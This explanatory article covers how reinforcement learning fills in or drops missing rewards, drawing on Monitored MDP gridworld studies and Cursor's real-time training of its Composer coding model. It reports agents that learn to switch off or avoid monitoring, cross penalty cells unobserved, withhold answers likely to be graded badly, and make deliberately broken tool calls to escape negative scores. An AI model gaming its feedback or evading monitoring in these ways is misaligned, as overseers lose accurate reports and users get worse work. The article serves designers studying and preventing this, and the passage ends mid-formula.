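# Filling in missing rewards with zero, a neutral value or failure

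## Why a missing reward needs a value, and what each value does

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores, or rewards. A person, a sensor or another program scores the agent's actions, and a training algorithm makes the actions that scored well more frequent. In practice many scores never arrive, although textbook accounts assume that one follows every action. For example, a user closes the chat window without rating the answer, or a patient misses the appointment at which a nurse would have measured whether the treatment worked. The algorithm still has to handle the unscored action, usually through a line or two of code in which a designer has chosen either to fill in a fixed number or to discard the sample. Both choices change what the agent learns, sometimes badly.

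### The basic terms

At every step, the agent is in a state, which is the information it has for choosing an action, such as a robot's position or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state. Since an action can have consequences much later, training aims to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes a hundred steps late adds about 0.37 to the return.

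Some algorithms estimate the return of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods, which are common in language model training, instead adjust the probabilities in the policy directly. They typically subtract a baseline from the reward first. The baseline is a reference reward, such as the average over several attempts at the same task, and the difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction causing a larger change.

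Suppose a language model writes four answers to one question, and graders give three of them +1, +1 and −1 but never get to the fourth. The baseline is the average of all four rewards, so the missing one needs a value. If the designer enters 0, the baseline is 0.25 and the ungraded answer has an advantage of −0.25, so training makes it slightly less likely. If the designer enters −1, the baseline is 0 and the ungraded answer has an advantage of −1. The choice also affects the graded answers, since the advantage of each good answer is 0.75 in the first case and 1 in the second.

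### A zero, a rare reward and an unseen reward

A reward of zero is a measurement. Something scored the action 0, and whether that is good depends on what other scores were possible. A sparse reward is mostly such zeros, with an occasional informative number. A chess program that gets 0 after every move and 1 for a win receives a reward at every move, but it must win by chance before it can learn much. An unobserved reward is one that the action earned, or would have earned, but that the learner never received.

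*Beyond Optimism* (2024), a paper on exploration when some rewards are invisible, separates sparse from unobservable rewards in this way and writes the unobservable kind as ⊥, a symbol for "no number". In one of its examples, an agent earns a positive reward by moving to the rightmost cell, and a button turns on monitoring, which makes rewards visible but carries a penalty. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and go to the rightmost cell, where the agent gets the reward without seeing it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point with a human supervisor who hands out the rewards. If the supervisor leaves, the rewards stop arriving, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. A designer who enters 0 for the supervisor's absence adds to the training data a claim about the task that no observation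 supports.

It is easy to fill in missing rewards with zero by accident. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, estimate how good a policy is from old records. They store each reward as O × R, where R is the reward and O is 1 if the record holds it and 0 if it does not, so a missing reward appears in the table as 0. They also keep O in its own column. Without that column, nobody who received the table later could tell a real zero from a missing reward.

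### What a designer can do with the gap

Any substitution of a number for missing data goes by the name of imputation in statistics, and a single fixed number that serves for every gap is a fill value. The options in use are these:

- Zero. Often nobody chooses it at all, since many programs create their tables full of zeros and then overwrite the cells for which data arrive.
- A neutral value, with which the designer hopes neither to encourage nor to discourage the action. It is usually the midpoint of the scale or the average reward.
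- The failure value: the lowest reward the task can give, or the reward for a failed attempt. It suits a designer who suspects that silence mostly hides failures, or who wants to deter the agent from causing silence.
- Dropping, also called masking or filtering, which leaves the sample out of the update. This looks like the honest choice because it invents nothing, but the policy still moves on the samples that remain.
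- A learned estimate. The designer fits a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of an action from the cases with a visible reward, and enters its prediction.

Zero can be the neutral value, the failure value or a high reward, depending on the scale. It is listed separately here only because people use it as though it always meant the same thing.

### Zero on three scales

Suppose an agent can either attempt a task and see its score, or take another route that brings no feedback, for which the designer has entered 0. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success scores s and a failure scores f, an attempt earns ps + (1 − p)f on average. Training that maximises reward leads the agent to the unscored route whenever that average is below 0.

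| Scores for failure and success | Average reward of an attempt | What 0 is on this scale | When the agent takes the unscored route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 2p − 1 | the midpoint | when p is below 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | p | a failure | never (at p = 0 the routes tie) |
| −1 and 0 | p − 1 | the best score | always, unless p is 1 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a scale from −1 to 0 that carries the same information. In a one-step task where every reward is visible, this shift doesn't change which action is best. But if missing rewards are still filled with 0 after the shift, the agent goes from never choosing the unscored route to choosing it nearly always. A programmer who shifts the rewards for an unrelated reason and forgets to shift the fill value therefore changes the task.

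If the fill value is c instead of 0, the agent takes the unscored route when p is below (c − f)/(s − f). This fraction is the fill value's position on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. If the fill value is three quarters of the way from failure to success, the agent attempts only what it gets right more than three times in four. In general, the agent takes the unscored route when the fill value exceeds the expected observed reward, regardless of the route's true value.

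The damage comes from the last clause. Suppose rewards run from −1 to +1 and an agent succeeds 40% of the time, so an attempt earns −0.2 on average, while the unscored route is truly worth −0.8. With a fill value of 0, the agent takes the unscored route and does worse than attempting by an average of 0.6 each time. If it succeeded 60% of the time, an attempt would earn 0.2 on average, so the agent would keep attempting and the wrong fill value would do no harm. A fill value misleads only when the expected observed reward lies between it and the true worth of the route. The same error can therefore go unnoticed in a competent agent but do serious harm to a weak one, and nearly every agent is weak at the start of training. An agent that could reach 90% with practice may begin at 20%, and the early updates then push it towards the unscored route, where it gets no practice.

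A very low number is not a safe default either. If the unscored route is truly worth 0.5 and an attempt 0.2, a fill value of −1 keeps the agent away from the better route, and −10 pushes it away more strongly. Wei and colleagues make a similar objection to assigning large negative values to missing rewards, because those values may not reflect the true rewards and can bias the result.

The average reward has a different weakness, in that it can be neutral across all the tasks together without being neutral for any single one. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with 20%. On the scale from −1 to +1, the easy tasks earn an average of 0.8, the hard ones −0.6, and all of them together 0.1. A fill value of 0.1 is well above what the agent can expect on a hard task and well below what it can expect on an easy one, so the agent will attempt the easy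 tasks and take the unscored route on the hard ones.

In longer tasks the same comparison applies to returns instead of rewards, and small fill values add up. A fill value of c at every step, forever, gives a discounted return of c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an agent that wanders forever without being scored and receives an imputed 0.02 per step has a return of 2. That is twice what it would get by walking straight to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task.

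The same arithmetic applies to blank answers in an exam, although this is only an analogy, since the score for a blank is visible and known in advance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that language models guess when unsure partly because the usual tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". This is the middle row of the table, where a guess is never worse than a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes keeping the blank at 0 and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, which gives the scale from −1 to +1 again; for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3); for t =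 0.9 it is 9.

A variant by Kalai and colleagues scores a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, which amounts to a fill value of t on the scale from 0 to 1 and gives the same threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put this rule in the prompts of 12 versions of four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models hardly followed it. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75, so the models were able to abstain. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, whereas a model that followed the rule would have abstained more.

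This does not contradict the preference rule, which describes what many updates do to a policy, because stating a number in a prompt does not update the policy. Still, Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, on targets that varied with the threshold, and its decisions did not consistently follow thresholds absent from the training. The arithmetic gives the direction in which a fill value pushes a policy and the point where a perfect optimiser would stop, but how far a particular model moves has to be measured by experiment.

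### Why the reward is missing

So far the unscored route has been unscored every time. More often, an action goes unscored only occasionally, and the harm depends on what causes the gaps. Statisticians classify these causes using a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which covers when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Stef van Buuren's textbook explains the three kinds of missing data with the example of a weighing scale, in the section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

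Data are missing completely at random when every measurement has the same chance of being lost. For example, a scale's batteries run out, and the objects due for weighing that afternoon have no recorded weight. Data are missing at random when the chance differs between groups that the record identifies but is the same within each group. For example, the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and the surface is recorded. Data are missing not at random when neither description fits, for example because the scale fails more often under heavy objects, so the chance that a weight is missing depends on the weight itself.

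Rewards are missing completely at random if the probability of seeing a reward is the same whatever the state, action and reward. They are missing at random if that probability depends only on the recorded state and action. They are missing not at random if it still depends on the reward after accounting for the recorded state and action, which is the definition Wei and colleagues adopt. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's paper did not use the phrase "missing completely at random". They also point out that later authors use "missing at random" in a weaker sense, about the pattern of gaps that occurred, and a stronger one, about every pattern that could have occurred. A learner whose policy changes after each update, and whose gaps change with it, seems to need the stronger sense.

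Filling in a fixed value is the most fragile of the options. If an action's true average reward is u, and a fraction m of its rewards are missing and filled with c, its average in the training data is (1 − m)u + mc. When m is the same for all actions, every average moves towards c by the same proportion and the best action stays the best. When m differs between actions, the order can change. Suppose success scores 1 and failure 0, action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 40%, and half of A's rewards but none of B's are missing, for reasons unrelated to success. With a fill value of 0, A averages 0.3 and B 0.4, so the agent learns to prefer B, the worse action. Because A's rewards are missing at random, dropping the missing rewards would have left the averages correct, as would a reward model for each action.

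Neither is safe when the gaps are not random, and the error can go in either direction. Wei and colleagues describe patients who are more likely to skip a quality-of-life questionnaire when their symptoms are getting worse, so an average over the completed questionnaires makes the treatment look better than it is. In their other example, advertising, a visit without a purchase is easy to record as a zero, but a large purchase often begins on a phone and ends on a computer, so the sale is not linked to the advertisement and the best outcomes go missing. The failure value might be a fair guess for the missing patients, but it would be far too low for the missing customers.

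A learning agent may be able to influence whether its work is scored. By the preference rule, training will lead it to avoid the score when it expects to earn less than the fill value. Suppose an agent drafts answers to questions that look alike in the log, and can submit each draft for grading or withhold it. Half of the drafts have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 20%, and the agent can tell them apart using internal information that the log does not record. If wrong answers score −1, right answers score +1 and missing scores are filled with 0, training leads the agent to submit the first half and withhold the second. The graded drafts average 0.8, while the withheld ones would have averaged −0.6. Dropping the gaps makes the agent look right 90% of the time, when the figure for all its drafts is 55%. A reward model trained on the graded drafts will also predict 0.8 for the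 withheld ones. The gaps may have been completely at random when training began, but the fill value turned them into the third kind by teaching the agent to withhold the drafts it expected to score badly.

Some evidence suggests that real models have an internal estimate of this sort and act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers measured the confidence of the model Gemma 27B in a separate phase and found that it predicted when the model would decline to answer. The switch was gradual and came at a confidence of about 39%, although nobody had given the model a threshold. An ordinary training log would contain the question and the reply but not the model's confidence.

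An agent can influence whether it is scored without producing the third kind of gap. In a gridworld where the agent can pay to see its reward, the log records whether it paid, and paying doesn't change what a move is worth, so a reward the agent saw on one visit can fill in for one it missed on another. The third kind of gap arises when something unrecorded both leads the agent to avoid the score and predicts what the score would have been.

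Even then, Wei and colleagues' method can sometimes repair the problem by using what happens next. A patient who skips the questionnaire still has blood tests and later visits on file, which give some indication of how the patient was doing. The method uses the cases with a recorded reward to learn how rewards relate to the following state, then uses that relationship to infer the missing rewards. The following state must be informative about the reward and not directly connected to whether the reward was recorded. Every possible reward, in every state and after every action, must also have some chance of being seen. A route that never brings feedback fails this last requirement because it provides no recorded rewards to learn from, so the designer can only assume a value.

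## A gridworld where the agent decides whether its reward is seen

The effect of a fill value is easiest to study in a small task where the best policy is obvious and the experimenter knows every reward, including those hidden from the agent. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) built several such tasks. The main one is a nine-cell grid in which the agent can accept a penalty to see its reward. They trained agents with five rules for handling hidden rewards. Filling in zero and discarding the samples with hidden rewards both failed in every version of the grid, though they had nearly opposite effects on behavior.

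### The environment and the monitor

A Monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, divides the agent's world into an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary MDP that produces a reward after every action. The monitor is a process that determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states (such as a camera being on or off), its own actions (such as asking for a rating) and its own reward, which is usually negative but can be positive. At each step, the agent observes both states and chooses an action for each part. It then always sees the monitor reward, but if the environment reward is hidden, it sees the symbol ⊥ instead of a number.

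The agent's task is to maximize the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, where rᵉ is the true environment reward and rᵐ is the monitor reward. This sum does not depend on what the monitor displays, so a reward of −10 counts as −10 even if the agent never sees it. A best policy therefore always exists, although the agent may have no way to find it.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that gets feedback from the homeowner and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, though the spill is just as bad. Treating the penalty as delayed until the owner comes home and complains would not always work, because the water may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill only where the owner won't notice. They warn that the robot should not learn from missing penalties that everything it does unobserved is equally good, or that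 it can escape penalties by avoiding or damaging the sensors.

Separating the environment from the monitor keeps the robot from learning either lesson, because the environment reward depends only on the environment's state and the action taken there. The robot can therefore apply what it learned about spills while the owner was home when the owner is away. This assumes that the owner's presence doesn't change the environment reward, which may not hold. For example, vacuuming is worse when the owner is asleep in the next room, so the designer would have to include the owner's presence in the environment as well as the monitor.

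Earlier work on "active" reinforcement learning let agents ask to see their reward, typically for a fixed penalty and with a guaranteed, accurate answer. In a Mon-MDP, the request can fail, the penalty can vary, and the agent may have to cross a room to switch the monitor on.

### A loop with a hidden penalty

The paper's smallest example has three states in a row, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B includes one move worth −10 and one worth +2, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C includes one move worth −1 and one worth +1, for a total of 0. Before each move, the agent chooses whether to have the move monitored, and monitoring doesn't reduce its reward. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is to go back and forth between B and C.

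Suppose the designer replaces ⊥ with 0. For each move, the agent can then ask for monitoring and record the true reward, or not ask and record 0. Since it maximizes what it records, every reward r effectively becomes the larger of r and 0.

| Round trip | True total | Recorded total with ⊥ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −10 + 2 = −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| B and C | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The agent loops between A and B and asks for monitoring only on the move worth +2. It loses 8 on every trip but records a gain of 2.

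With a fill value of c, each reward r becomes the larger of r and c. The loop between A and B looks better when c is above −2, and the agent finds the right loop when c is below −2. A very low fill value does no harm here because the agent can always replace it with the true reward by monitoring, which carries no penalty in this example but does in the grid.

The same chain also shows a problem unrelated to missing rewards. Programmers often clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable. Clipping turns the −10 into −1 and the +2 into +1, so the two loops look identical even to an agent that monitors every move.

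### Three grids and five rules

In the 3×3 grid, the agent starts in the top-left cell and moves left, right, up or down. Reaching the goal earns 1, stepping on a penalty cell earns −10 and all other moves earn 0. An episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. Parisi and colleagues used three versions:

- Simple has no penalty cells. With each move the agent can ask for monitoring, which costs 0.2 and shows the reward. If it doesn't ask, it pays nothing and gets ⊥. The best policy is to walk to the goal without ever asking.
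- Penalty has the same monitor and adds penalty cells. The best policy is to go around them, again without asking.
- Button has penalty cells but no action for asking. A button on the wall of the bottom-right cell switches the monitor on and off, and every step with the monitor on costs 0.2. The monitor starts on or off at random. The best policy is to avoid the penalty cells and, if the monitor is on, to switch it off on the way to the goal.

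In all three versions, the agent has to observe its rewards long enough to learn them and then stop, to avoid the penalty for observing.

All five rules are variants of Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry, called a Q-value, for each combination of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry towards r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state). Once training is over, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the main experiments, γ was 0.99, every entry started at −10, and the learning rate was 1, so each update replaced the old entry completely. The share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero over 10,000 training steps. Parisi and colleagues repeated every experiment with 100 random seeds, and each rule gave the same result every time.

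| Rule for ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | fails | fails | fails | the agent pays to see good rewards and crosses penalty cells unmonitored |
| Ignore the sample | fails | fails | fails | the agent pays at every step, or moves at random when the monitor is off |
| Two value functions, joint choice | optimal | optimal | fails | the agent walks into a wall |
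| Two value functions, sequential choice | optimal | optimal | fails | the agent leaves the monitor on |
| Reward model | optimal | optimal | optimal | nothing |

### Why zero-filling hides the penalties

In the Simple and Penalty grids, asking for monitoring doesn't affect where the agent ends up, so only the immediate rewards matter when it decides whether to ask.

| Cell the agent moves to | Recorded if it asks | Recorded if it doesn't ask | True reward if it doesn't ask |
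|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty cell | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty cell | −10 − 0.2 = −10.2 | 0 | −10 |

The agent asks to see its reward only at the goal, where asking gives a recorded reward of 0.8 instead of 0. In the Simple grid, this loses 0.2 per episode. In the Penalty grid, the agent also has no reason to avoid penalty cells, because an unmonitored one now looks the same as an empty one, and it loses 10 each time it crosses one. Yet a log of the recorded rewards would show the agent collecting 0.8 at the goal and no penalties.

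In the Button grid, the agent learns to cross penalty cells to press the button and then walk to the goal. Reaching the goal would record 0 with the monitor off, but with it on the agent records 1 minus 0.2 for each monitored step, which is more than 0 if there are fewer than five such steps.

An appendix to the paper tests two other fill values. With −10, the lowest environment reward in the task, the agent always seeks monitoring, since losing 0.2 on an empty cell is far better than receiving an imputed −10. With 1, the highest, it never seeks monitoring and never goes to the goal, because reaching the goal would stop the imputed 1s. Wandering forever at 1 per step has a discounted return of 100, compared with 1 for finishing. In the Button grid, an agent trained this way avoids the penalty cells while the monitor is on, goes to the button, switches the monitor off and then wanders through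 all the cells, including the penalty cells. Parisi and colleagues call this the worst of the three settings.

None of the three values produced the best policy, and no other constant could have, even in the Simple grid, because one number has to stand in for a reward of 1 in one place and 0 in another. If the fill value c is below −0.2, the agent pays for monitoring at every step. If c is between −0.2 and 0.008, the agent pays only at the goal. Above 0.008, it never finishes, because delaying the goal by one step earns c + 0.99 × 0.8, which is more than 0.8. The agent would skip monitoring on its last move only if c were at least 0.8, but at that value it never makes the move.

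### The starting value as a hidden fill value

Q-learning still has a fill value even if it discards the samples with ⊥, because it chooses actions by comparing table entries, and every entry has an initial value. In the Simple and Penalty grids, the agent never sees a reward for an unmonitored move, so that move's entry stays at its initial −10. The entries for monitored moves rise to their correct values: 0.8 for the final move to the goal, −0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.592 for the move before it, and so on. The agent therefore asks for monitoring at every step, just as it did when the designer deliberately filled in −10.

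When the agent doesn't ask, the rule also discards the monitor reward of 0, even though the agent sees it, because the update needs the sum of both rewards. That 0 would have shown the agent that not asking avoids a penalty of 0.2.

If the monitor is on at the start in the Button grid, the agent walks to the goal without ever pressing the button and receives a penalty at every step. With the monitor off, it moves at random because the entries for those states all still have the same starting value.

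If the starting value acts as a fill value, changing it should change what the agent learns. Parisi and colleagues tested this with starting values of −10, 0 and 1. With −10 and 0, the agent learned to reach the goal and always asked for monitoring. With 1, it never asked and moved at random forever. Every monitored move is worth less than the starting value of 1. The last move to the goal is worth 0.8, and any other monitored move is worth at most −0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.79.

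This is easy to miss because programmers normally choose starting values to speed up learning. High starting values are a standard way to encourage exploration. They make an untried action look attractive, so the agent tries it, and the result lowers its value to a realistic level. But when the algorithm ignores unscored samples, trying an action that goes unscored doesn't change its value, so it stays attractive. For the reward model, a high starting value only slowed learning.

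The starting value also differs in scale from an ordinary fill value, because it replaces the whole return after an action rather than the reward for one step. At γ = 0.99, a starting value of 1 corresponds to an imputed reward of 0.01 per step forever, which is above the 0.008 at which the agent stops going to the goal. Policy gradient methods choose actions without a table of action values, so discarding samples affects them differently.

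### Keeping two sets of values

The next two rules use the monitor reward even when the environment reward is missing. The algorithm keeps one table for environment rewards, which it updates only when it sees them, and another for monitor rewards, which it updates at every step. The environment table doesn't distinguish monitored from unmonitored visits to a cell, so once the agent has seen −10 on a penalty cell, the low entry applies to both kinds of visit. This is why both rules solve the Penalty grid.

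With joint choice, the agent adds the two tables and takes the action with the highest sum. This fails because each table's values are calculated as if all later actions will be the best ones for its own kind of reward. The paper isolates this fault in another three-cell chain, where the agent starts in the middle. Moving left earns an environment reward of 1, moving right earns a monitor reward of 1, and either move ends the episode, while staying earns nothing. The sum for each move is 1, but the sum for staying is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, because the environment value is based on moving left next and the monitor value on moving right. The agent can't make both moves, but staying has the highest sum, so it stays and earns nothing.

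Something similar happens in the top-left cell of the Button grid when the monitor is on. In the environment table, going down along the safe path has the highest value. In the monitor table, going right across the penalty cells has the highest value, because it is the quickest way to stop losing 0.2 per step and this table doesn't include those cells' penalties. The sum of the two tables is highest for going up or left, so the agent walks into the wall.

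Sequential choice avoids the conflict by first picking the environment action from the environment table and then choosing a monitor action. Parisi and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy under the same conditions as the reward model, provided that some policy that is best for the environment alone is also best overall. The Button grid doesn't meet this extra condition. Pressing the button is an environment action that brings the agent no closer to the goal, so the agent never selects it from the environment table and the monitor stays on.

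### Learning the rewards themselves

The last rule replaces ⊥ with R̂(s, a), a running average of the rewards the agent has seen for that environment state and action. If the Nth observed reward is r, the new average is ((N − 1) × old average + r)/N. The Q-learning update uses R̂ plus the monitor reward at every step, even when the environment reward is visible.

Once the agent has seen each reward, it values an unmonitored move to the goal at 1 and a monitored one at 0.8. The values are −10 and −10.2 for a penalty cell, and 0 and −0.2 for an empty cell. Monitored moves are always worth exactly 0.2 less because 0.2 is deducted for asking to see the reward, so the agent stops asking but still avoids the penalty cells. This was the only rule that found the best policy in all three grids.

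Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to a best policy in any Mon-MDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that three conditions hold:

1. From any combination of environment and monitor states, the agent can reach every other combination.
2. For every environment state and action, the reward is visible at least some of the time, so an agent that explores forever keeps seeing it.
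3. The monitor is truthful: it shows either the true reward or ⊥, never a different number.

The agent must also keep exploring forever while its random moves become rarer, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The first two conditions guarantee that the agent sees every reward infinitely often, and the third guarantees that the rewards it sees are correct. The running averages then approach the true average rewards, and from there the method behaves like ordinary Q-learning, which is known to converge.

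Clipped rewards violate the third condition. A reward that is never visible violates the second.

The three conditions, as stated, allow rewards to be missing not at random. When rewards are random, the proof needs a further condition that rules this out. The grids don't have this problem, but it occurs, for example, when an action earns +1 or −1 with equal probability and the monitor hides every −1. The three conditions then hold, but the running average comes out at 1 instead of 0.

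### What it costs to learn with hidden rewards

Hidden rewards slow the reward model down even when it works. Parisi and colleagues compared it with an "oracle", an agent that gets the same monitoring penalties but always sees its reward. They also added three harder monitoring setups. In the first, one of five monitors is on at each step, chosen at random. Querying that monitor shows the reward but carries a penalty of 0.2, while querying any other gives a bonus of 0.001 and shows nothing. In the second, the monitor starts on and has a 20% chance per step of switching off for the rest of the episode. In the third, the monitor has a battery that lasts seven steps, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 if it reaches the goal with the battery empty.

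The table gives the average number of training steps before a rule settled on the best policy. Where some of the 100 runs failed, a percentage shows how many succeeded.

| Monitor | Oracle | Reward model | Sequential choice | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 134 | 130 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 533 | 535 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | never | never |
| Five monitors | 1,568 | 2,146 | 1,639 | never |
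| Random switch-off | 1,911 | 2,109 (97%) | 2,728 (72%) | 2,755 (73%) |
| Battery | 2,157 | 2,252 | never | 2,940 (99%) |

Zero-filling and ignoring are absent because neither found the best policy in any run. The reward model is the only one of the five rules that worked with every monitor, though it isn't always the fastest. With five monitors, the 0.001 bonus for asking the wrong one hinders it. Until the agent has seen the reward at the goal, that bonus looks better than losing 0.2 to see another zero, so the agent discovers the goal's value mostly through random moves. A better explorer would try new actions only when it knows the monitor is on.

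The gap widens when the rewards are noisy, because one observation is no longer enough to tell how much an action is worth. After Parisi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reward model needed 10,790 steps in the Simple grid against the oracle's 6,703, and 11,312 against 5,640 in the Button grid. The two-table rules never reached the best policy with noise, but that comparison is probably too harsh on them. With a learning rate of 1, each noisy reward overwrites the previous estimate, so their tables can't settle, whereas a reward model, which the oracle also had, averages the noise away.

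A table with an entry for every situation is feasible for nine cells but not for a real house. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the tables with neural networks and trained a simulated robot to water eight plants in a 10×10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. Replacing missing rewards with zero or ignoring them could again produce worse policies, while a learned reward model came close to the best policy in some of the tasks. It sometimes did so even when some rewards were never visible, by generalizing from the plants whose rewards were. This generalization can also lead to mistakes when an unmonitored situation resembles a monitored one but has a different reward.

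Neural networks also make the hidden fill value harder to find. In a table, an action that never shows its reward keeps the initial value the programmer gave it. But actions in a network share parameters, so training on the visible rewards also shifts the estimates for the invisible ones to values nobody chose.

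## A coding agent trained on user feedback, with invalid tool calls discarded

Parisi and colleagues knew every reward they hid in their gridworlds, so they could calculate exactly how much harm each rule did. A company that trains a model on live use doesn't know the missing rewards. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, twice found that its agent was increasingly taking actions that avoided a bad score. The first time, this happened because Cursor had chosen to discard samples. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November. Both failures happened before the sale.

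### From user reactions to rewards

Composer is Cursor's own language model for programming. When a user asks it to fix a bug, for example, it works by calling tools: it writes a short structured command, and the editor responds by opening a file, running a program or changing some code. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. A simulator can copy the user's computer fairly well but not the user, so Cursor also trains the model on real sessions, a method it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe the cycle:

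1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions.
2. Software in the editor records how users react, and Cursor converts the reactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites and, if it finds no significant regression, releases it.

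The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Speed matters because policy gradient methods assume that the samples come from the policy they are updating, which would not be true of samples from last week's model.

Users mostly give this feedback without meaning to. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano describes looking for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about an output, but declines to discuss the reward itself. Other accounts from Cursor suggest what these signals might be. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz measure how much of the agent's code is still in the user's files after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read the user's next message, since a user who moves on to another feature is probably satisfied and one who pastes in an error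 report probably isn't. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and written comments. Cursor uses these measures to evaluate its product, but has not said which of them it also uses in the reward.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions of the model. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margin of error. The test also compares whole versions of the model, so it doesn't show how much either of the fixes below contributed.

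### The discarded tool calls

A tool call is invalid if, for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out a required argument. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that an invalid call looks like a technical fault rather than an attempt at the task.

Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An ordinary failure could earn a negative reward, but an attempt with a broken call never could. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls in the training data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how common the broken calls became or how quickly they disappeared.

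Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate. The model may well have had some internal estimate of its chances of success, but the training algorithm would have produced the same drift toward broken calls even if the model had no plan. Cursor has not published its update rule, so the illustration below uses a standard policy gradient method.

A language model assigns each possible action a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so raising an action's logit makes that action more likely relative to the others. After each sample, the algorithm raises each action's logit by A(1 − π) if the model took that action and lowers it by Aπ if the model took another one, where π is the action's probability and A is the sample's advantage. A learning rate scales all these changes.

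Suppose that on a hard task the model produces a working solution 20% of the time (reward +1), a failed one 70% of the time (reward −1) and a broken call 10% of the time. The baseline is 0. The table shows how each outcome changes the logit of the broken call.

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage | Change in the broken call's logit | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.2 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
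| Failure | 0.7 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| Broken call, dropped | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, scored −1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.09 |

If the designer drops the broken calls, the expected change is −0.02 + 0.07 = +0.05. If the designer scores them −1, it is −0.02 + 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.04. The rise in the first case comes from the failures, because each one makes failing less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including the broken call. Dropping the broken calls removes the penalty that would offset this increase.

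This example treats success as an action that the model can choose. If it could, the logit of success would rise by 0.3 per update, six times as fast as that of the broken call, and the broken call's logit would stop rising once successes were as common as failures. But on a task that is too hard for the model, it can choose only between a proper attempt and a broken call, and two in nine proper attempts succeed whatever it does. The attempt's logit then falls by 0.05 while the broken call's rises by 0.05, and this continues until the model breaks nearly every call. This fits the pattern at Cursor, where the broken calls appeared on tasks the model was likely to fail.

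### Dropping a sample fills it with the baseline

Dropping a sample is the same as setting its reward to the baseline, because a sample with that reward has zero advantage and so doesn't affect the update either. In the gridworld, Q-learning that ignored unscored moves kept using the starting values in its table for those moves. A policy gradient method has no such table, so it in effect uses the baseline instead.

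The general formula makes the comparison with other fill values easy. Let π be the probability of a broken call, m the average reward of the scored attempts at this task, and c the fill value for broken calls. The expected change in the broken call's logit is

π(1 − π)(c − m).

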